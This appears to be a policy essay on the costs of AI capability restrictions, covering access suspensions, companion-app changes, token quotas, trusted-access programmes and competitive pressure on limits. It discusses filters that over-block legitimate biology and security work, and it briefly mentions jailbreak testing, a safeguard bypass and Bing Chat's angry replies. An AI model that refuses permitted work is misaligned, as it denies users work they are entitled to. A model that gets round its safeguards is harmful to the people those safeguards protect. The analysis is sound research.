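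The June tests provide better evidence on safety, at least for the original filters. In over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though the British AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. One outside partner tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. These results mainly concern cybersecurity, and they predate the rewritten biology classifier. Someone would have to run the same attacks against the old and new biology filters, and publish both results, to show how much the August update reduced safety.

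## Natural experiments: what happened when access was cut

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 show how often its filters acted, but not what users did afterwards. Sudden losses of access provide better evidence on that. They are natural experiments, meaning events outside the researchers' control that change conditions for some people and not for others like them. Users do not choose to lose access, but they often choose which model to use. The most productive programmers may be the ones who try every new release, so some of the difference in output between models may come from the people using them.

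Most of the studies below use difference-in-differences. Suppose output falls by 5% in a country that loses access and by 2% in neighbouring countries that keep it. Researchers attribute the 3-point difference to the loss of access, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Complete cuts, often ordered by governments, probably overstate how many people would switch services under a partial cap chosen by a deployer. People who lose a service entirely have to replace it or do without, but under a cap they may stay and accept less. These studies also measure only losses to users, not harms prevented.

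### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted about four weeks. Three papers compare Italian programmers' activity on GitHub with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe: *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023); its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024); and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

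| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Time studied after the ban began | 5 working days | 4 working days | 8 weeks, half of them after the ban |
| Main result | Releases fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered | No significant overall change in output | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

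The 50% fall is the most striking result and the least reliable. A release is a version of a program ready for others to download, and most programmers rarely publish one. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. It was also the only significant effect among the 16 in the paper's main table, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. The paper's 2024 version no longer relies on releases. Its margin of error still allows for a fall of up to about 4% in the chance that a programmer produced anything on a given day.

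Even in the 2024 version, the chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by about a third. Less experienced users, however, were about 10% more likely to record some output for the first two working days after the ban, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down, since beginners find wrong code harder to spot, but can't rule out that ChatGPT had simply been distracting them.

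Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with beginners losing the most productivity. More experienced programmers lost more in learning and collaboration. Across all users, the use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% during the ban, and code reviews, discussions and issue reports rose by 9.6% once ChatGPT returned. They consider four days too short a period because programming goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. That is plausible, but the papers also use different comparison countries and measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined several kinds of activity into a measure of productivity. Both measures are based on activity, which does not always reflect progress.

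Many Italians looked for ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the ban raised Google searches about VPNs by 52 points, on a 100-point scale, on the first working day. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a way in or had given up. Some internet users also hide their location with a network called Tor. The use of Tor bridges, which are entry points that are harder to detect, rose by about 10% over the week.

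The ban did not cover GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, so the measured losses are probably smaller than a fully enforced ban on all such tools would have caused. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, which might explain why the fall in releases appeared only among users with an organisation, if that fall was real. Attackers are not bound by such employer rules, so a restriction that is easy to get around can hinder rule-abiding users more than the people it is meant to stop.

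### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that the concern was about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, which turned out to be the Amazon researchers' technique.

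Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, believed the government had wanted this all along, according to *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

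Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the suspension was rather like sending every request to a fallback model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8. The study is based on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that become part of a program when someone merges them.

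The programmers switched models within a day. While Fable 5 was available, they named it as the model they had used in 82.3% of their pull requests. During the suspension, they named it in 0.9% and Opus 4.8 in 74.6%. Opus 4.8 had scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard programming benchmark.

The programmers seem to have got about as much done during the suspension. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). One of several alternative analyses showed a significant gain of 3.6 points, but the others did not. The programmers opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Hua also found no significant gain in merging after five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next.

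By this measure, moving to the next-best model seems to have done little harm to everyday programming. Hua attributes this to people mostly giving models tasks that the older ones can already do. But these programmers were already merging almost 93% of their pull requests within a week before the release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, so a merge usually means only that the author considered the work finished. The measure would not capture an extra hour of debugging or a hidden fault in the code. Users had also had only three days to start relying on Fable 5, and a ban after a year could do more damage.

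After the suspension, only 26.9% of the programmers' pull requests named Fable 5. This may reflect the price or interruptions as much as the programmers' preferences. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they had to pay for it by use. The new classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work.

The study doesn't show how many people switched to rival companies' models, because the shares cover only pull requests written with Claude. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was filling the gap. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that by 1 July the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

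### Losses that do not show up in output

A small diary study gives a better idea of what a count of finished work can miss. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, went without language models for four working days. They had agreed to this beforehand, so it was not a natural experiment.

Some participants put tasks off until the study ended, and others dropped them. One student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. A private English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding materials took much longer. These losses would barely show up in a count of completed tasks, because people lowered their standards or made up the time themselves.

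Participants also understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and felt more strongly that the results were their own. Some asked other people for help and found them more useful than a model. All ten participants thought that relying on models had held back their skills.

The study probably understates the disruption from an unplanned cut, which could come in a week when people need the tool. One participant would not have taken part if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

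### What security teams said they lost

Two days after the order on Fable 5, more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift it. They included people from Adobe and Nvidia (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). In their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they argued that taking the best models away from defenders was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. They also argued that these models were not uniquely good at finding flaws and, as Anthropic also argued, that other models could reproduce the results that had prompted the order.

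These two arguments are in tension, because a defender who can get the same result from another model loses little when Fable 5 is suspended. Both can be right if the safety gain was even smaller than the loss, or if the suspended models were better at work that the disputed research did not test.

Fable 5 was a poor tool for specialised security work because its classifiers blocked much of that work. The signatories themselves wrote that its protections had been a source of jokes on launch day. Losing access probably hurt most defenders in ordinary code repair. Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that defenders need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works.

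The few organisations with Mythos 5 may have lost more. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The two searches may have differed in effort and scope, so the model may not explain the whole difference. The example shows what such models can do for defenders, but it does not measure what anyone lost in June. Most of the loss from a two- or three-week suspension would be delay, which would leave flaws open somewhat longer.

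The signatories gave no example of a flaw that someone had missed because of the ban, though two days was hardly long enough for one to emerge. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. His argument, like Moussouris's objection to the new classifier, depends on attackers already having comparable models. If they don't, keeping a stronger model out of their hands may justify a short delay for defenders.

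### When the product is a relationship

Someone attached to a particular AI companion may not accept a substitute, whereas a programmer can switch models in a day. Replika is an app in which people talk to a simulated friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind Replika, then removed erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats this removal as a natural experiment. The removal resembles a capability restriction more closely than a national ban does, because users kept the app and lost one function.

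According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), roughly half of Replika's users had made their companion a romantic partner. On a Reddit forum with 60,000 members, users wrote that they felt rejected and that their companions had been "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts. The share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% before the change to 0.65% after it.

A fivefold rise is good evidence that the change caused distress, but weak evidence of how many people suffered. One unhappy user can write many posts, contented users had less reason to write, and those who quietly left do not appear at all. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users who had joined before February restore their old companions, so it is hard to know whether the distress would have faded as people adapted.

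Keeping the account open did not prevent the loss, because some users concluded that the companion was no longer the same being. Researchers call this identity discontinuity. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of users who lost companions under new Chinese rules, reviews earlier research in which users similarly questioned whether moving a companion elsewhere preserved its identity.

Character.AI, another companion service, gave its users more warning. In October 2025 the company announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it capped their chats, initially at two hours a day. Because the restriction is based on age, it is better targeted than Luka's change, which also took a function away from adults.

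Researchers could use the age threshold to measure the effects by comparing the wellbeing of users just under 18 with that of users just over 18, who are otherwise much alike. They would also have to follow both groups outside Character.AI, because a 17-year-old who moved to a companion app with weaker protections, or who lost an important source of comfort and told nobody, would look like a success in the company's own figures.

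## Who bears the costs

Users who lose a companion, a coding model or an answer about toxins can usually say what they lost, but the people a restriction protects usually don't know they benefited, because they can't tell that a filter prevented an attack on them. Most of them have never used the model. This group can be very large. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Anthropic's strongest security models, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

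Some effects of a restriction are more visible to the deployer than others, which can push its decisions in either direction regardless of whether the restriction does more good than harm. Blocked users complain and cancel subscriptions, but no one reports an attack that was prevented, so the deployer hears mostly reasons to loosen the restriction. However, a disaster traced to its model would be widely reported, while the useful work a filter prevented would not, which gives the deployer a reason to keep the restriction too tight.

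| Who pays | What they lose | Do the deployer's figures record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users in restricted fields | Answers, or the quality of answers | The blocks, but not the lost work |
| People who cannot buy or prove their way out | Access that others get | Only if they apply and the deployer rejects them |
| Businesses that build on the model | Products they cannot offer | Partly, as lower sales |
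| Third parties | Repaired software, new medicines | No |
| The deployer | Revenue, reputation, staff time | Mostly |

Biologists bore much of the burden of Claude Fable 5's early release. Anthropic's example of useful but risky research is the work behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A broad filter on toxins would probably have flagged such work, and if that had delayed the drug, patients would have borne most of the loss.

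### The same quota in two languages

A token limit restricts some people more than others because of the language they write in. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gives common sequences of characters their own tokens. Developers build tokenizers from large samples of text in which English is far more common than most other languages, so an English word often takes one token, while a Gujarati word may take many.

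*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared translations of the same sentences and found that their token counts differed by a factor of up to 15. Developers have since reduced the gap for some languages. When OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokenizer in May 2024, it reported that one short greeting fell from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 27 to 24 in English.

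Suppose a deployer is choosing between a context cap of 8,000 tokens and a quota of 1 million tokens per conversation. Each turn adds ten sentences as long as that greeting. The quota counts everything the model reads, including the earlier turns, which the server resends each time.

| | English, old tokenizer | Gujarati, old tokenizer | English, new tokenizer | Gujarati, new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
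| Tokens per sentence | 27 | 145 | 24 | 33 |
| Sentences that fit under the cap | 296 | 55 | 333 | 242 |
| Turns before the quota runs out | 85 | 36 | 90 | 77 |

With the old tokenizer, the cap leaves a Gujarati speaker with less than a fifth of the text that an English speaker gets. The quota is less unequal in a conversation, because the number of tokens used for rereading earlier turns grows with the square of the number of turns. Gujarati takes 5.4 times as many tokens per sentence, so an English speaker gets 2.3 times as many turns before reaching the quota. For separate short questions, which require no rereading, the English speaker would get 5.4 times as many.

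These ratios come from a single greeting, and they do not carry over to other models because developers use different tokenizers. A deployer that is short of chips has reason to count tokens, since computing costs depend on them. There is less reason to count them for a safety limit, because an attack plan is no more dangerous when it takes more tokens to write. An attacker who knows English can also switch to it to use fewer tokens, an option that someone who reads only Gujarati does not have.

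### The case for trusted access

Trusted access programmes try to spare legitimate users by checking the person as well as the request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. By default, the service flags the request or GPT-5.5 declines it. For a verified defender, the same model writes the demonstration and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but still declines to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, writes an attack for the live website and tests it on the test server.

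Verifying who sent a request gives a filter information that the text lacks, so it can reduce false positives without weakening the filter for everyone else. In the earlier worked example, a filter wrongly blocked about 10,000 requests and prevented 1.9 harms. If the senders of 8,000 of those requests verified their identities, and no attacker did, the number of wrongful blocks per harm prevented would fall from about 5,260 to about 1,050.

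Early access can also give defenders a head start. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By that month, its first Glasswing partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic considers checking, reporting and patching flaws to be the new bottleneck, so giving more organisations a model that finds them may help less than one might expect from that count, unless they also get help with repairs.

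Keeping the group small also has a safety benefit, because each new member is another account that an attacker could steal. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of having its account stolen. The chance of at least one theft a year is then 18% with 200 organisations, while with 200,000 the deployer should expect about 200 thefts a year. The 0.1% is invented, but the calculation shows why the programmes require so much account security.

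### Who gets in

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Anthropic's named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Most were included because many others depend on their software. This is a sensible way to share a scarce resource, but it favours organisations that are already large. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that even CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, was not among the first to get access.

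Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 members would be at most one in a thousand of them.

The company's broader route is its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, as of October 2026:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
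|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system's security | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans, reviewed together with the US government | Up to 25 |

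An individual applying for access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Everyday secure programming does not require this verification or approval.

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 and is now part of the Daybreak product line. In April the company was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for clear criteria and automated identity checks, on the grounds that a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is much more open than choosing 200 partners, at least for the lower tier.

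The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers little for the most sensitive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three arrangements answered requests for advanced security work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, for organisations in the higher tier, Daybreak Red: 95%

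Blue removed the separate cyber filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining refusals presumably came from the model's training. The test consisted of requests that OpenAI meant for Red, so the 2% does not measure how useful Blue is for ordinary defence. But anyone who needed answers to those kinds of requests and could not join Red gained almost nothing by being verified.

Individuals cannot apply for Red, and the gap in access now extends to newer general models. OpenAI reduces refusals for independent researchers who pass the identity check for Blue, but only on the older GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These researchers still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models.

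Access for biology work depends even more on belonging to an institution. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work. The program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and applicants must prove their affiliation and show that the research fits their institution's mission. A retired virologist or a scientist between jobs may have the necessary skills but no institutional affiliation.

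### Who stays out

Independent researchers and small firms have trouble proving they qualify for access, as well as paying for it. A small security-testing firm without an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Someone who has just started a one-person firm would meet neither requirement. OpenAI says individual Daybreak users must also set up a physical security key.

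These checks have a rationale, since a criminal can register a company in a day but would find it harder to fake a year-old registration. But they measure how well established an applicant is, which is only loosely related to honesty or skill.

The same conditions are harder for researchers in poorer countries to meet. Anthropic's programme requires a paid plan, and a fixed dollar price takes a larger share of their income. A company that tests a national power grid outside the United States also needs approval through a process that involves a foreign government. Anthropic says it intends to extend Glasswing to many more countries. Admission rates by country would show whether researchers in poorer countries fail the checks or never apply.

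Some users can get help with the price. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access. Anthropic has a plan for scientists, which the head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory must register for, and lets any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. However, users who can pay must still prove they are eligible, and OpenAI tells customers that buying its services does not guarantee them access to Daybreak.

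How much small firms lose when they can't use a restricted model depends on how good the alternatives are. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. High token costs and changing access rules make it nearly impossible for such companies to use the best American models consistently. But Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies that panicked about not having Mythos found plenty of flaws with ordinary models. The security company Aisle, which combines several models, found 6 of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the widely used program Curl, while Mythos Preview found one.

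The Curl result is not a fair comparison, since the two searches may have differed in effort and timing. Still, a firm that has not fixed the flaws it already knows about gains little from a model that finds more. Restricting such a model does more harm to specialists who have already found what ordinary models can find, and to the people who rely on the software those specialists check.

### Businesses downstream

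A company that sells security services can pass the benefits of trusted access on to small customers that would never qualify themselves. It can also lose its market if a competitor gets access first. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from using their access in products for customers and runs a separate partner programme for this. In August, OpenAI allowed large companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco to build the models into their products and services.

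Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. A security firm's staff may use Claude for a client as long as the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. This rule keeps unverified customers from using a verified firm's access, but it also rules out a security assistant that a small company could question directly.

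Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Small competitors have fewer staff and contacts for such lobbying. Deployers also lose sales and have to review applicants, but selective access lets them charge for a capability that they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. A deployer that profits from restricting access has less reason to approve legitimate users quickly.

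### Limits at work

When an employer bans or limits AI tools, its staff either lose the help those tools would give or get around the limit. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Almost half of employees who used AI at work reported using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as putting company information into public tools, and 57% said they had hidden their use and presented AI-generated work as their own.

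These figures do not measure how many people evade a ban. An employee can break a policy by pasting a confidential file into an approved tool, or hide permitted AI use out of embarrassment. People may also be reluctant to admit to either in a survey.

Danish data suggest that an employer's attitude affects whether workers use AI chatbots. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where they did not. Encouragement may not explain the whole gap, because employers who encourage AI may also have jobs that suit it better. Lack of encouragement is also much milder than a ban. Still, many employees start using these tools without being asked, as the 47% figure shows.

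A ban on an AI tool is meant to protect customers from data leaks, but it can fail them if employees switch to personal accounts that the employer cannot monitor. Suppose 500 employees use an approved tool, and after a ban 400 stop while 100 secretly keep using AI with the same kind of files. Customers are safer only if a secret user is less than five times as likely to leak their data as an approved user. The 400 employees who comply lose the tool either way.

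## Whether limits survive competition

Customers who dislike a deployer's limit can go to a competitor, much as employees who dislike their employer's ban on AI can use a personal account. If enough customers leave, the deployer has to choose between the limit and the revenue, and in theory many will choose the revenue. Companies facing strong rivals have both loosened and tightened limits, and their reasons are hard to separate.

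### Two firms and one limit

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat careful AI development as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Every company would be better off if they were all careful, but each can gain by being less careful than the rest. Their example of what a company can give up by being careful is a speed limit on self-driving vehicles. This is very close to a capability restriction, since the car could go faster but the company does not let it.

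The table below applies their reasoning to two deployers with the same limit. The numbers are invented annual profits, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| A drops the limit | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by dropping the limit. B is in the same position, so both drop it and earn 7 instead of 10. Neither has taken customers from the other, and both now face more accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity.

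Askell and colleagues assume that getting ahead of rivals brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that this may be wrong, because latecomers can learn from the leader's work and often do better.

The table is also based on the assumption that the limit is worth having. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war has the same structure, and customers benefit from it. If a filter mostly blocks harmless homework questions, users benefit when a competitor forces the deployer to remove it. A dropped limit is therefore not in itself evidence that competition has made anyone less safe.

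### Leads, rivals and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful the leader of a race can be without losing. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

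Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking does not pay as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than

Δ ÷ *e*

so the leader chooses that level, up to the maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. Once the lead is as large as *e*, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

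Having more teams makes a narrow lead more likely. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers these chances to 42% and 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous. In the two-team case with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is only 50% if neither team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. This is compatible with a more recent finding by Fudenberg and Koh, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The teams in the 2013 model choose once and have no agreement to keep, but firms that agree to hold back need to see whether the others are doing so. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

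The race model fits deployment limits only loosely. A context cap on a chatbot does little to slow research, and a deployer that loses customers one month may win them back the next. Askell and colleagues expect repeated competition to make cooperation easier, since firms can build trust and retaliate against those who break it. But the model is too optimistic about deployers in one respect. It assumes that a disaster harms the winner as much as anyone, while the victims of a misused chatbot are often not the company's customers.

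### What can keep a limit in place

Some buyers prefer a safer product. Suppose that when only one firm drops the limit, these buyers move to the other, so the firm that drops it earns 9 instead of 13 and the firm that keeps it earns 6 instead of 4. Each firm now does best by doing what the other does. A should keep the limit if it thinks B is more likely than not to keep it, so the outcome depends on whether the firms trust each other to do so.

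Buyers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues doubt that most customers can judge a complex AI system, and waiting to identify unsafe systems by their failures could be disastrous. Buyers also have more reason to pay for their own protection than for other people's. A company that fears losing its data may choose ChatGPT because it offers Lockdown Mode. A student whose biology question goes to a weaker model gets a worse answer and no personal benefit. If buyers behave this way, competition should preserve limits that protect the customer and weaken those that protect everyone else.

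Liability can preserve a limit even when buyers don't care about it. Suppose that, in the original table, dropping the limit exposes a firm to 4 in expected damages. A firm that drops it alone then earns 9, less than the 10 it earns by keeping it. If both drop it, each earns 3, but either could earn 4 by keeping it. Each firm therefore earns more by keeping the limit whatever the other does, so both keep it without having to trust each other.

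Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulators, courts and customers impose costs of this kind. The threat of these costs is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and against diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, because nobody can trace the damage to a single company.

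A clear lead also helps, and experiments with people suggest that falling behind makes players less careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a two-player race designed by Domingos and Han, in which a safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a player who always chooses the unsafe move would typically finish 4.5 steps ahead of one who never does. Each unsafe move raises the player's risk of losing all winnings at the end.

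*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants tended to choose the unsafe option more when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. The participants were individuals playing a short game, but the result matches the theory. If it holds for companies, the deployers most likely to drop a limit are those trying to catch up, and the leader's good behaviour may not restrain them.

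### Bing Chat's turn limit

Microsoft loosened its limit on the length of Bing Chat conversations step by step. It launched the chatbot in February 2023 with no limit, and within days users were reporting angry and confused answers. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) quotes an exchange in which the chatbot told a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". Microsoft then imposed a cap and began raising it almost at once.

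| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The dates and figures come from Microsoft's posts and from press reports, including Digital Trends (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

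Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long conversations could confuse the model. It defended the cap by noting that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The 1% figure understates the cap's effect because it covers only conversations far longer than the cap allowed. A turn is a question and an answer, so 50 messages are 25 turns if Microsoft counted both sides. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) cites a Microsoft spokesperson who said that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. By the same count, the other 10% lasted more than seven turns, so a five-turn cap would have interrupted all of them, as well as sessions of six or seven turns. The cap therefore affected at least ten times as many conversations as the 1% figure covers, though some of the longest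 were probably attempts to provoke the chatbot, so not every interruption was a loss.

User demand is the best-supported reason for the first increase. The cap drew a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users wanted longer chats back, and it raised the cap from five turns to six as a first step. It gave no sign that it had fixed the underlying fault in those four days.

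A repair probably explains part of the later increases. Bing Chat had sometimes mixed up the user's questions, the search results and its own answers. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, Microsoft introduced a tagging system that helped the model distinguish them, and raised the cap to eight turns the same week. On 8 March Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, credited steady engineering progress for the rise to ten. If the repair worked, a ten-turn conversation in March may have been safer than a six-turn conversation in February. Outsiders cannot check this because Microsoft did not publish how often long conversations went wrong before and after the repair.

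Rivalry is a plausible explanation for the increases, but it has the least direct support. Google had unveiled its chatbot, Bard, just before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, and Neowin (2023) later said that Microsoft was adding features much faster than Google. But Google did not open Bard to the public until 21 March, when Microsoft had already at least doubled the cap. ChatGPT was available throughout, although it came from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. The timing of the increases is also weak evidence, because Microsoft raised one limit or the other six times in six weeks, so almost any rival's launch in that period would have had an increase soon after it.

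Bing Chat still had slowdowns and errors in early March, and gHacks suggested this was one reason the daily cap stayed at 100 when the conversation cap rose. If so, Microsoft had different reasons for the two caps, even though it introduced them together.

### Clauses about rivals

Several developers have said that they may lower their safeguards if a rival does without them. These statements appear in safety frameworks, which set out how developers will handle dangerous capabilities. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 6 of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025 compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

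| Company | Version | What the framework allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
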